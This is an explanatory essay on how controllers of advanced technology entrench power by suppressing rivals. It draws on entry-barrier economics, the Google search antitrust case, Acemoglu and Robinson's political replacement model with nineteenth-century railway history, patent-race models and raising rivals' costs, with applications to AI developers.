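# How those who control advanced technology can entrench their power by suppressing new competitors

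## What does it mean to entrench power by suppressing competitors?

To entrench power is to use a present advantage to make being replaced less likely. A railway company does this when it buys a competing line, and a government does it when it bans the opposition's newspapers. Those who control an advanced technology can often do it by keeping new competitors from starting or growing. Economists, historians and political scientists have studied this practice. People who work on AI policy also study it, because few organisations have the resources to build the most capable AI systems.

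The incumbent is the firm, state or ruling group that holds the leading position. An entrant is a new firm, state or group that could challenge it. The incumbent stands to lose its rent, which in economics means income above what a competitive position would yield. It may also lose power, which Stead and Hobbs, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, define in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist.

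### The owner of the only bridge

In a hypothetical river town with a single ferry, a builder spends $500,000 on a toll bridge. Travellers switch to it because it is quicker, and the ferryman goes out of business. The builder now leads because the bridge is better, not because anyone stopped the ferryman from operating.

Suppose the owner makes the most money by charging a $3 toll, and 300,000 travellers will cross at that price over the life of the bridge. Leaving aside upkeep and interest, the owner takes in $900,000 and clears $400,000 after the cost of building. That surplus is rent. If someone built a second bridge to compete for it, the toll would fall to $2. The lower toll would bring 400,000 crossings, shared equally, so each owner would take in $400,000. The newcomer, having spent $500,000 to build, would lose $100,000. So no one builds a second bridge, even though the owner has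 done nothing to prevent it, because the town is too small to pay for two.

The figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows a model in Schmalensee (2004), *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*. In that model, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises (Q = 1 − P), serving one more customer costs nothing, and every entrant must first pay an unrecoverable ("sunk") cost F. A monopolist then earns 1/4. N entrants can cover their costs alongside it only if F is below 1/(N + 2)², or 1/9 for a single entrant. If F is between 1/9 and 1/4, the market therefore has room for only one profitable firm. The incumbent's own past entry cost doesn't affect this result, because the incumbent can't recover it whether or not others enter.

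Whether this counts as an entry barrier depends on the definition. Joe Bain, writing in 1956, called a barrier any advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. The bridge owner has a barrier by that definition. George Stigler's 1968 definition includes only costs that entrants must bear and established firms do not, so it would not count this as a barrier, because the owner paid $500,000 too. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace how American courts have used both definitions, with opposite results. Schmalensee prefers Bain's for judging whether newcomers could undo an incumbent's hold on prices. Bain's is therefore also better for studying entrenchment, though a barrier in this sense may exist without anyone being at fault.

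McAfee and Mialon also count costs that only delay entry as barriers for the purposes of antitrust, the law against monopolies and cartels. Delay helps anyone trying to entrench their power, because the rent they collect in the meantime can pay for the next defence. In the bridge example, the delay ends when the old bridge needs replacing, since the owner and a challenger then face the same cost. McAfee and Mialon also claim that large scale deters entry only where customers find it costly to switch. This seems too strong, because travellers in the example switch freely and the second bridge still loses money.

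Then an engineer works out how to build a bridge for $350,000. A second bridge would now make a profit, and the owner could lose up to $500,000 in tolls. The owner could lower the toll or widen the roadway, competing as before with the ferryman by offering travelers a better deal. But the owner also has four ways to keep the engineer out of the market.

Suppose the owner of a town's only bridge wants to stop an engineer from building a second one. The owner can deny the engineer a necessary input by buying the only other stretch of bank firm enough to carry a bridge and leaving it empty. (Economists call it foreclosure when a firm denies rivals an input, a customer base or a sales channel that they need.) The owner can also buy the engineer's company or hire the engineer. A third method is to get the rules changed, perhaps by persuading the town council to grant an exclusive charter or to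 hold new bridges to a standard that the old one does not meet. Finally, the owner can use force or sabotage, such as having someone saw through the new bridge's pilings at night.

All four methods have drawbacks, and any of them can fail. A buyout needs a willing seller and may encourage other engineers to come forward in the hope of being bought out too. A charter lasts only as long as the council supports it. Sabotage carries the risk of prison, unless the owner is the government. A state can use all four methods itself, but a firm that wants the rules changed has to persuade a state to change them.

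### Telling suppression from success

Real cases tend to mix merit, cost and exclusion. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found all three at Google, which handled 80 per cent of American search queries in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent by 2020. The court attributed this partly to merit, since Google had hired thousands of skilled engineers and built the best search engine in the industry. Cost also protected Google, since a world-class search engine would require $2–4 billion a year in research and development alone, according to one document in evidence. In 2021 Google paid more than $26 billion to browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers that made it the default search engine, under contracts that also kept them from preloading a competitor. The court held that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly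 through those contracts.

The contracts also make the categories hard to keep apart because they affected the quality of rival products. Companies improve their search engines by studying what users do, so an agreement that steers most queries to Google leaves its rivals with less to learn from, and their products end up worse than they might have been. Google's lead in quality is real, and the court found that exclusion helped sustain it.

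Google rejects this reading. On appeal, it argues that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law and that this principle decides the case, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states that sued want the appeals court to ban payments for default placement. They describe entrenchment when they say that, without a ban, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). The dispute was still open in October 2026, when both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Koenig, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, 2026).

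A large market share, even one that has lasted fifteen years, does not prove that a firm suppressed its competitors, because a firm that is simply better would have it too. A challenger's failure is weak evidence for the same reason. Neeva, a search start-up, entered the market and left within four years. Google blamed Neeva's decision to charge subscriptions, while the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that poor access to distribution had contributed significantly. Both explanations may be right. The plaintiffs also argued that Google showed monopoly power by offering less privacy than its small rival DuckDuckGo without losing users. The court rejected this evidence because users might just prefer better results. The continued growth in searches did not help Google's case either, because even a monopolist wants more queries when answering each one costs almost nothing.

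Better evidence begins with a specific, optional act by the incumbent that makes little sense unless it keeps somebody out, such as buying a riverbank and building nothing on it. Adding capacity usually makes sense for other reasons, which is why Schmalensee criticises Judge Learned Hand's 1945 judgment for treating new plants built by the aluminium maker Alcoa as exclusionary. One also needs a challenger who had a reasonable chance of succeeding, some evidence that the act affected that challenger, and no benefit to customers large enough to explain the act. Internal memos showing intent to harm competition help, although the court in the Google case ruled that it did not need to find such intent. The most persuasive evidence comes from what happens after the obstacle is removed. If three new bridges go up within a few years of the charter's expiry, the charter had probably been preventing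 them.

Courts can settle for less than proof that a rival would otherwise have broken through. As the law firm Jenner & Block notes in *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, the judge asked whether the contracts "reasonably appear capable of significantly contributing to maintaining" Google's monopoly power. Anyone who wants to know how much suppression has mattered, in history or in AI, has to attempt the harder question of whether a rival would have succeeded without it, and will often end up with a probability at best.

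Showing that someone was excluded also doesn't prove that the exclusion was wrong. A council is right to refuse a permit for a bridge that is likely to collapse, even though this excludes the builder.

### Rivals in the market, at home and abroad

An incumbent's challengers have different aims, and the methods available for suppressing them differ too. An economic rival wants the incumbent's customers. A political challenger at home, whether a party, a movement or an ambitious general, wants to take its office or rewrite the laws that favour it. A rival state wants to match it in wealth and arms, and no court has authority over both. A firm can legally outbid a competitor but not imprison him. Governments can often imprison domestic opponents, but against a foreign state they have to withhold goods, threaten or fight.

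Success against one kind of challenger can still help against another. The bridge owner can use the rent to pay for a friendly candidate's election to the council, which then renews the charter that protects the rent. When such arrangements are common throughout an economy, political economists speak of extractive institutions, meaning rules that concentrate power and let a narrow group take income from everyone else while limiting entry. If the bridge carries the only road to the frontier, its owner can also argue that a price war would weaken the nation's defences, and a government worried about a foreign rival may listen. Stead and Hobbs describe a similar possibility in AI, where an actor that controls infrastructure governments and industries cannot do without might use it to dictate terms and resist regulation.

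A government that suppresses its own inventors to feel safe at home may eventually have worse weapons than a neighbouring state.

### How developers make and sell an AI model

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple calculating units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains how developers arrive at these weights. They first collect and clean an immense quantity of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, they run the data through the network for weeks or months and adjust the weights to reduce the network's errors, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Post-training then turns the raw model into something people can use, which takes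 less computing but a great deal of human labour.

Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity needed to build an AI model and then to answer each question customers ask it. Some developers own their compute and others rent it. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A frontier developer is an organisation that builds systems from scratch at or near the highest level of capability available at the time.

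Developers release models as either closed or open-weight. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's machines, and customers pay to send it requests through a website, an app or an API, which lets one company's software call on another's. The developer can cut off a customer at any time. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back.

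Developers can also use distillation to cheaply acquire abilities that someone else has already paid to develop. They train one model (the "student") on the outputs of a stronger one (the "teacher") so that it gains similar abilities. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The method works even if the teacher is a closed model whose weights the student's developer has never seen. But because it needs a teacher to copy from, it cannot by itself produce abilities beyond those of the best existing models.

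The bridge example applies fairly well to the AI industry. The cost of pre-training would protect the leading developers even if they all behaved perfectly. Distillation resembles the engineer's cheaper method, except that the incumbent can complain, with some justification, of copying. The levers also have counterparts. A supplier can refuse to sell chips, a large company can buy a promising start-up or hire away its staff, a legislature can require a licence that only big firms can afford, and a state can sabotage a foreign data centre.

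How much harm this could cause is a separate question. Stead and Hobbs reserve the phrase "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for a situation far beyond market dominance, in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader risk, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". It reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who could see one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. The risk ranked fourth of 24 AI risks in severity, at 3.47 out of 5 and 0.02 below the top, and second among the experts' main concerns. Those who rated it put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions) at 18 per cent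 under present practice and 11 per cent with pragmatic countermeasures. The panellists were specialists in AI risk without a record as forecasters, so these percentages are better evidence of how worried the field is than of how likely such harm is.

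## Why would rulers block a technology that makes their country richer?

Some rulers have blocked technology that would have made their subjects richer, even though they could have taxed the gains. Francis I, emperor of Austria until 1835, refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), who take this story from the historian Jerome Blum, argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that rulers reject a useful innovation when it makes them more likely to lose power. They call this the political replacement effect, after the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that a monopolist gains less than an outsider from an innovation because it partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns.

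A ruler who would lose power by accepting a new technology could not enforce a deal to compensate him for it. If railways make the country 10 per cent richer, the winners could pay the emperor to accept them and still come out ahead, but they would have to go on paying after he had lost the power to make them.

### Extractive and inclusive institutions

Francis could stop the railway because Austria's institutions were extractive and gave him the final word on any proposal for change. Inclusive institutions spread political power and let most people enter markets and keep what they earn. An extractive society can still protect property very well for a few people. Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) cites colonial Barbados, where English planters held their plantations securely while the enslaved majority had no right even to their own labour.

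Extractive institutions tend to last because wealth and political power reinforce each other. Acemoglu distinguishes de jure power, which comes from formal rules such as who may vote, from de facto power, which comes from money, organisation or the ability to threaten violence. People who hold both kinds write the economic rules, which determine who will have the money to influence later rules. In the second half of the nineteenth century, for example, many Black farmers in what is now South Africa were starting to prosper. White colonists disliked the competition and wanted cheap labour for their own farms and mines, so they took land from the Black population, which left the farmers with less money to oppose later laws.

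Elites may resist change because they fear losing income or because they fear losing power. Acemoglu now thinks both motives matter. A landlord whose monopoly would collapse will fight a new technology if the state has no practical way to tax the winners and compensate him. In the 2006 article, he and Robinson played down the income motive, arguing that a group strong enough to block a technology could instead let it in and tax the proceeds. A group can do this only if it expects to stay in power, so they built their model around the fear of losing power.

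### The ruler's choice

In the model, a ruler and his citizens make their choices in a fixed order, which repeats every period:

1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α. If α is 1.1, output rises by 10 per cent. Adoption costs nothing.
2. Everyone learns what it would cost the country to replace the ruler.
3. The citizens keep him or replace him.
4. If there is a new ruler, he decides whether to adopt the technology. He always does, because it gives him more to tax.
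5. Whoever is now in power sets the tax and collects it.

Replacing the ruler costs a share of output that varies by chance. The cost can be negative if he is so incompetent that the country gains by removing him. It averages μ if he has adopted the technology and γμ if he has refused it, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 of that average. μ measures how secure the ruler is, and γ, which is at least 1, measures how much innovation erodes that security. With μ = 0.2 and γ = 4, removing him costs an average of 20 per cent of output if he has adopted the technology and 80 per cent if he has refused it.

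Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons why innovation might weaken a ruler. It may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners. It may also make unrest harder to predict. Suppose a ruler knows that 3 of his 12 provinces are rebellious. He can post a third of his army in each. If a new industry could cause unrest anywhere, he has to spread the same soldiers over all 12. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that γ is at least 1, so their model leaves out technologies that make rulers safer, which rulers would have good reason to adopt. Better surveillance tools, which some people expect AI to provide, are one example.

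If the ruler has adopted the technology, the citizens have it whether he stays or goes, so they replace him only if the cost of doing so is negative. His chance of staying is then 1/2 + μ. If he has refused it, replacing him also brings in the technology, so they replace him if the cost is at most α − 1. His chance of staying is then 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1). The model uses a function P to set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

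Holding power is worth α times as much with the technology as without it, because tax revenue rises with output. The ruler therefore adopts if

α·P[1/2 + μ] ≥ P[1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)].

The working paper version, which Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) circulated four years earlier, uses the same notation and condition. With α = 1.1 and γ = 4, three rulers who differ only in their security choose as follows. The last two figures in each row are the chance of staying in power multiplied by what power is then worth.

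| Security (μ) | Chance of staying if he adopts | Chance of staying if he refuses | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.77 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The weakest ruler adopts the technology because his citizens are more likely to throw him out if he doesn't. The strongest adopts it because nothing can dislodge him and he collects more tax. A ruler of intermediate strength blocks it because he is safe if he refuses, while adopting brings a 30 per cent chance of losing everything, which a 10 per cent rise in revenue does not make up for. With these values of α and γ, the ruler blocks whenever μ is between about 0.05 and 0.41.

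Acemoglu and Robinson also give a simplified condition, under which the ruler blocks if γ > α + 3(α − 1)/(2μ), but it ignores the cut-offs in P. At μ = 0.5 the right-hand side is 1.4, which leads to the wrong conclusion that the strongest ruler would block a technology that can only benefit him.

Blocking a technology always hurts the country as a whole. The working paper includes a proof that a planner who cared only about output would always adopt the technology, since it raises output and makes a bad ruler easier to remove.

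### Why the ruler never refuses a doubling

If the technology doubles output (α = 2), the ruler adopts it however large γ is, provided that μ is at least 0. His chance of surviving adoption is then at least one half, and a one-half chance of twice the revenue is worth as much as keeping the present revenue for certain, which is the most he could get by refusing.

This result depends on some convenient assumptions. The one-half comes from the even spread of replacement costs around μ. With a different distribution, a ruler who adopted might have only a 20 per cent chance of surviving, and doubling output would not be enough to persuade him. The result also requires that everything he gets from power grows in proportion to output, that he cares only about his average income, and that losing power leaves him with nothing. A king who expects to be executed if overthrown might turn down a much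 larger gain.

In the model, a ruler with μ = 0.2 and γ = 4 accepts a single technology that doubles output (α = 2) but refuses a 10 per cent improvement every time one comes up, even though eight of them would more than double output. Industrialisation arrived in many steps, so the result for α = 2 may have little bearing on it.

Acemoglu and Robinson relax the last of these assumptions by giving the ruler an extra rent that doesn't grow with technology, such as income from estates worked by serfs. With α = 2, γ = 4 and μ = 0.4, the ruler stays in power with a probability of 0.9 if he adopts the new technology and 1 if he refuses. Suppose his future taxes are worth 1 without the technology and his future land rents are worth 10. Adopting would double the country's output and his taxes, giving him 0.9 × (2 + 10) = 10.8, but refusing gives him 1 + 10 = 11, so he refuses. A better-educated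 workforce makes him more willing to adopt, because it makes industry more valuable relative to land. A ruler who fears industry therefore has a reason not to build schools.

### Railways and revolution in the nineteenth century

Austria-Hungary and Russia provide the clearest evidence that rulers thought this way. From the 1790s, senior Austrian officials feared that large factories would create a working class open to revolutionary ideas, and they preferred to keep people on the land. Work on the first steam railway began only after Francis I died. After the revolution of 1848, the government began to promote industry and freed the peasants from their feudal obligations.

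In Russia, the finance minister of Nicholas I opposed railways because they encouraged "frequent and useless travel", according to the working paper. During Nicholas's reign, from 1825 to 1855, Russia opened a short line to the palace at Tsarskoye Selo in 1837 and a much longer one from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1851, so Acemoglu and Robinson overstate the case when they write that it built only one. But Russia began building railways on a large scale only after it lost the Crimean War, when Alexander II also freed the serfs and introduced a Western legal system. Industry then brought unrest to the cities and, in 1905, a revolution, so the earlier fears were reasonable.

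British landowners, by contrast, did not block industrialisation even though it lowered the value of their land, which counts against the idea that elites resist only to protect their incomes. Acemoglu and Robinson think these landowners felt safe because the House of Lords protected their interests, many had money in trade, and they extended the vote in stages, in 1832, 1867 and 1884. They did eventually lose power, so either they didn't foresee it or they thought that losing it slowly was the best they could get.

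Germany is a better test because the same group changed its mind. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Prussia's landed aristocrats, the Junkers, opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism. From the 1850s they formed an alliance with the rising industrialists, and the constitution of the new empire gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the upper chamber, enough for its conservatives to block most national laws they disliked. Once they had this protection, they stopped opposing factories. However, Prussia may also have feared falling behind Britain and France, which were industrialising at the same time.

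The model represents these fears as a risk of invasion that falls as output rises. Take, for example, a ruler with μ = 0.2 and γ = 4 whose country has an even chance of being conquered if he refuses a new technology. If the technology adds 30 per cent to output, it raises the chance of escaping conquest from 50 to 65 per cent. Without the foreign threat he would refuse, because adopting is worth 0.91 to him and refusing is worth 1. With the threat, adopting is worth 0.59 and refusing 0.50, so he adopts. If the technology adds only 10 per cent, adopting is worth 0.42 under the same threat and refusing is still worth 0.50, so he refuses. A foreign threat therefore changes a ruler's mind only if the technology reduces the risk of conquest enough.

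Japan fits this account well. Its military government, the Tokugawa shogunate, had prohibited almost all overseas trade until an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. The men who took over in 1868 industrialised quickly while securing their own power. They stripped the great lords of their power, left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government, and copied a Prussian constitution that kept the oligarchy in control. Russia's defeat in the Crimea had a similar effect. Acemoglu and Robinson group Austria's turnaround after 1848 with these cases, which seems wrong because the threat there came from the empire's own subjects.

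These cases show fairly convincingly that some rulers blocked railways and factories for political reasons. They are much weaker evidence that rulers of middling security block the most. Nobody measured μ, so a historian who sees a ruler block industry can always conclude that he was insecure. The working paper has this problem with the Ottoman Empire and China, whose rulers look secure enough to have welcomed industry. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers were less secure than they seem. Ottoman elites deposed and beheaded many sultans, including Selim III, whom they overthrew in 1807 after he tried to modernise the army and the taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson may be right, but their theory is hard to test if rulers who seem to contradict it can be reclassified as insecure. They call their readings of history "speculative".

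The industrial figures that Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce also complicate their explanation. On an index where Britain in 1900 is 100, manufacturing per head in Germany rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913. Over the same years, Japan rose from 7 to 20 and Austria-Hungary from 11 to 32. So Japan, which supposedly embraced industry, and Austria-Hungary, which supposedly came to it too late, both nearly tripled their manufacturing per head. From 1800 to 1860, Spain's figures were the same as Austria-Hungary's, and Italy did worse, although Acemoglu and Robinson don't describe anyone blocking industry in either Spain or Italy. Rulers' fears were probably one of several causes of slow industrialisation.

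### Letting the technology in and keeping people out

An elite can also keep a technology for itself, rather than refuse it or let everyone use it. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) describes how long-distance trade at first opened up politics in Venice. Newly rich merchants ended the doge's hereditary rule in 1032 and set up a Great Council to constrain him in 1172. They also developed the *colleganza*, a contract under which one partner put up the money for a voyage, another travelled with the goods, and they divided the profit. This gave a man with no capital a way to become rich.

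From 1297, some of Venice's wealthiest families made membership of the council hereditary and restricted access to the most profitable trade. Puga and Trefler traced 8,178 council members and their families' use of the *colleganza* before and after these changes. They also studied 6,959 marriages between 1400 and 1599 and found that powerful families married each other to monopolise the galley trade. Venice went on trading for centuries, and its elite opposed newcomers rather than commerce itself.

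A simple model in the *Nobel Lecture* helps to explain why rulers might block such a technology. Suppose an elite earns 100 a year if it blocks a new technology. If it allows open access, it earns 120 a year but has a 50 per cent chance of losing power after the first year, in which case it gets only 40 a year from then on. An elite that values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's puts the value of blocking at 1,000 and the value of open access at 840, so it blocks. If it valued next year's income at only 40 per cent of this year's, it would allow open access, which would be worth 173 against 167 for blocking. Caring about the future usually encourages investment, but here it makes the elite more conservative because it gives more weight to the income it could lose in later years.

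Now suppose the elite can admit the technology but reserve it for its own members, earning 110 a year with only a 5 per cent chance of losing power. The patient elite values this at about 1,070, more than either alternative. Acemoglu mentions Egypt, where generals have become business owners, as an example of an elite taking over new economic roles. The public gets some of the technology's benefits but hardly any chance to compete.

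Acemoglu's *Oligarchic Versus Democratic Societies* (2008) explains why a society ruled by its main producers may do well for a while. The producers protect their own property and keep their taxes low, which encourages them to invest. They also restrict entry, which reduces competition for customers and holds down wages because fewer firms compete for workers. A democracy is more likely to tax them heavily and let others in. The oligarchy may grow faster at first, but the best entrepreneurs of one generation are rarely the best of the next, so keeping newcomers out does more economic harm over time, and the democracy may eventually overtake it.

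An elite can keep control after formal reform. In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that when an elite loses de jure power, it has more reason to invest in de facto power, through lobbying, bribery or violence. It often has an advantage because it has few members, each with a lot at stake. In the simplest version of their model, the extra effort fully offsets the reform, so economic policy favours the elite as often as before. After the American Civil War, for instance, freed slaves gained the vote, but Southern planters kept most of their land, and white Southerners used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away.

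North, Wallis and Weingast (2009) argue in *Violence and Social Orders* that restricting entry helps to keep the peace. In what they call a limited access order, powerful people with armed followers divide up valuable privileges, such as land, offices and trading monopolies. Each of them would lose income if fighting broke out, so each has a reason not to start it. The privileges are valuable only because most people can't have them. A reformer who abolished them overnight would also remove their holders' reason not to fight each other.

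Acemoglu sees the same privileges as a cause of conflict, because they make power more worth fighting for and leave those without it poorer and angrier. He points to Syria and Libya, where repression of the 2011 protests led to war and the collapse of state institutions. The two views are compatible, because privileges can keep the peace among armed groups that already share in them while giving excluded groups a reason to fight. Which effect is larger depends on whether the excluded can get weapons and organise. Even where North, Wallis and Weingast are right, their argument only justifies giving privileges to people who could start a war, which doesn't include a monopolist who has no army.

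### The dispute over whether institutions make countries rich

This theory is famous largely because of a statistical claim that extractive institutions keep countries poor. Rich countries tend to have better courts and safer property, but that may be partly because they can afford them. To separate cause from effect, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson compared death rates from disease among European settlers in different colonies in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001). They argued that few Europeans came to colonies where death rates were high, and the colonisers there set up institutions to extract wealth from the local population, while settlers in safer colonies demanded rights for themselves. If these old death rates affect incomes today only through the institutions they led to, economists can use them to estimate how institutions affect incomes.

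In his *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu repeats the analysis with recent data on income and the rule of law. Settler deaths account for 41 per cent of the variation in the rule of law among former colonies. An extra point on the World Bank's rule-of-law index, on which most countries score between −2 and 2, multiplies income per head by about four and a half. Even if the true effect were half that percentage increase, it would still be very large.

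In a comment on the original article, Albouy (2012) pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries had no death rate of their own, so Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had given them figures from elsewhere. They had also combined the death rates of labourers, bishops and soldiers on campaign, though soldiers on campaign die faster than people in a settlement. When Albouy allowed for these problems, the link between deaths and institutions became unreliable. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that he had dropped almost 60 per cent of the sample, including all of Latin America, and had classified the campaigns inconsistently. They also found that limiting the influence of extreme death rates made their results stronger.

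Albouy discarded some useful information, but he was right that a death rate copied from one country to another isn't a second piece of evidence. The true relationship may be strong, but the data can't establish this with much precision. The new estimates in the Nobel lecture don't help, because they use the same death rates published in 2001.

Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004), in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, objected instead that settlers brought their education as well as their demands for rights, so settlers' death rates can't show which of the two made a country rich. They also criticised the usual measures of institutions, which give a dictator a good score if he chooses to respect property, though nothing forces him to continue. In their view, many poor countries grew first under dictators who chose good policies and improved their political institutions later.

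In *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development* (2014), Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson responded by using the presence of Protestant missionaries in the early twentieth century, who often founded schools, to estimate the effect of education separately. Institutions still had a large effect, and education had a more modest one. This answers the claim that education explains everything, although missionaries might also have influenced a country in other ways. It does less to answer the complaint about measurement. Whether the law binds a ruler or the ruler is just behaving well for now matters a great deal to anyone thinking of building a rival firm.

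If the cross-country estimates, which rely on settlers' death rates, turned out to be worthless, it would be impossible to say how much poorer extractive institutions make the average country, or to count on a closed society falling behind its competitors. But the political replacement effect does not depend on those estimates. It follows from a ruler's incentives, and the Austrian and Russian evidence shows that some rulers acted on them. The Venetian evidence would also be unaffected, since it comes from the records of a single city. There would still be good reason to expect insecure elites to block technologies or reserve them for their friends, but less reason to expect them to lose power as a result.

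## When does a dominant firm gain more by excluding a rival than the rival gains by entering?

The political replacement effect is named after an argument about firms, which can measure the effect of a rival's entry in money. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares the value of a cost-cutting invention to a monopolist with its value to an outsider who licenses it to a competitive industry.

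Suppose a product costs $60 to make, and customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. A monopolist charges $80, sells 20 units and earns $400. An invention then cuts the cost to $40. The monopolist's best price is now $70 and its profit is $900, a gain of $500. In a competitive industry the price would already be $60 and firms would sell 40 units, so an outside inventor could charge a royalty of $20 a unit and collect $800. If the invention cuts the cost to $10, the outsider collects $2,025 and the monopolist gains $1,625. The $400 difference is the profit the monopolist was already earning.

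Arrow's ranking can reverse for new products, because a monopolist that sells both the old and new versions can charge different customers different prices. Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent. If newcomers could enter with their own inventions, he regarded the situation as "more nearly competitive than monopolistic".

### Outbidding the entrant

In Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's 1982 model, an incumbent monopolist and an entrant compete for a patent on a new technology, and whichever spends more on research is certain to get it. Suppose the monopoly is worth 100, and each firm will earn 35 if the entrant wins. The patent is then worth 35 to the entrant and 65 to the incumbent, which keeps 100 instead of 35 even if it never uses the patent. The incumbent can always outspend the entrant because competition lowers prices, which in this example would leave the two firms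 with 70 between them.

This doesn't contradict Arrow, who calculated only what a monopolist gains from a better technology. If the patented method is no cheaper than the old one, Arrow's monopolist would pay nothing for the patent, since the firm earns 100 with or without it. Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent would pay up to 65 for the same patent, because it would lose that much if a rival got it.

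*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) lists the assumptions behind the result. The highest spender must be almost sure of winning, the patent must be the only way to enter the market, and the incumbent must be the only firm already there. If many firms share the market, each has less reason to pay for a defence that also protects the others. The entrant must also be unable to sell its patent to the incumbent. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant 1982) shows that if firms can trade patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. This reduces research spending but needn't open the market to competition, because the entrant can then sell the incumbent a patent that is worth 35 to the entrant for up to 65.

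There is some evidence of defensive patenting by drug companies. In *Strategic Patenting*, Frakes and Wasserman (2025) studied patents on biologics, medicines made from living cells. They conclude that some patenting strategies serve to exclude rivals and seem to delay biosimilars, the near-copies that compete with biologics. Their evidence on delay is descriptive, so it can't rule out other causes.

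### Why incumbents still lose races

In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum reversed Gilbert and Newbery's result with a model in which spending more on research improves a firm's chance of discovery but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 a year from its product, and an innovation would make that product worthless and earn whoever discovers it 150 a year. If the challenger is nowhere near success, making the discovery a year earlier would gain the incumbent only 50 but the challenger 150. If the challenger is about to succeed, the incumbent will lose its 100 anyway, so it has as much to gain as the challenger.

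The incumbent never has more to gain than the challenger and often has less, so it invests less. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) concludes that the incumbent will win the patent less than half the time. When Reinganum extended the model to a series of such innovations, each leader held a temporary monopoly until a more inventive challenger replaced it.

Her result depends on the innovation being both large and uncertain. Gilbert notes that if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent may invest more than twice as much as the entrant, even when discovery is uncertain. Incumbents are therefore most likely to pre-empt modest improvements that they can predict.

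### Raising a rival's costs

A firm can also try to drive out a rival by selling below cost, which economists call predatory pricing. But a dominant firm sells more units than its rival, so it loses more money, which a Cato Institute essay calls the theory's "fatal flaw". *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper method, which is to make it more expensive for the rival to operate.

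Suppose a large mechanised firm and a group of small firms sell the same product, and customers buy 200 − P units when the price is P dollars. Each unit costs the large firm $20 to make. The small firms' costs start at $20 a unit, and each further unit costs $1 more than the last. The large firm earns the most by charging $65, at which it sells 90 units for a profit of $4,050 and the small firms sell 45. An industry-wide wage agreement then adds $20 to the small firms' cost per unit, because they rely on manual labour, but only $5 to the large firm's.

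1. At the old price, the small firms would lose money on their most expensive units, so they make fewer.
2. Some of their customers turn to the large firm.
3. The large firm raises its price to $72.50, sells 95 units and earns about $4,510, despite its higher costs.
4. The small firms now sell only 32.5 units, though none of them has to close.

The agreement lets the large firm sell its original 90 units for $10 more each, so it gains from any agreement that adds less than $10 to its own unit cost. It would gain less if customers could easily do without the product. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of the *Pennington* case, in which a wage contract hurt labour-intensive firms more than their dominant competitors. A dominant firm can also persuade suppliers not to sell to a rival, or lobby for a product standard that it already meets.

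Raising a rival's costs has other advantages over predatory pricing. The incumbent profits immediately, without waiting for the rival to fail, so its threat is more believable. But customers usually lose from the start, whereas predatory pricing gives them low prices for a while.

### Contracts that leave an entrant with too few customers

An incumbent can ask customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. The legal scholar Robert Bork argued in 1978 that this couldn't be a profitable way to create a monopoly, because customers would demand too much in return. Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley (2013), in *Exclusive Dealing*, illustrate his argument with a retailer that buys 30 units at the competitive price of $10 and gains $450. At a monopoly price of $25, it would buy 15 units and gain only $112.50. It would want the $337.50 difference to sign, but the monopolist would earn only $225 from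 supplying it.

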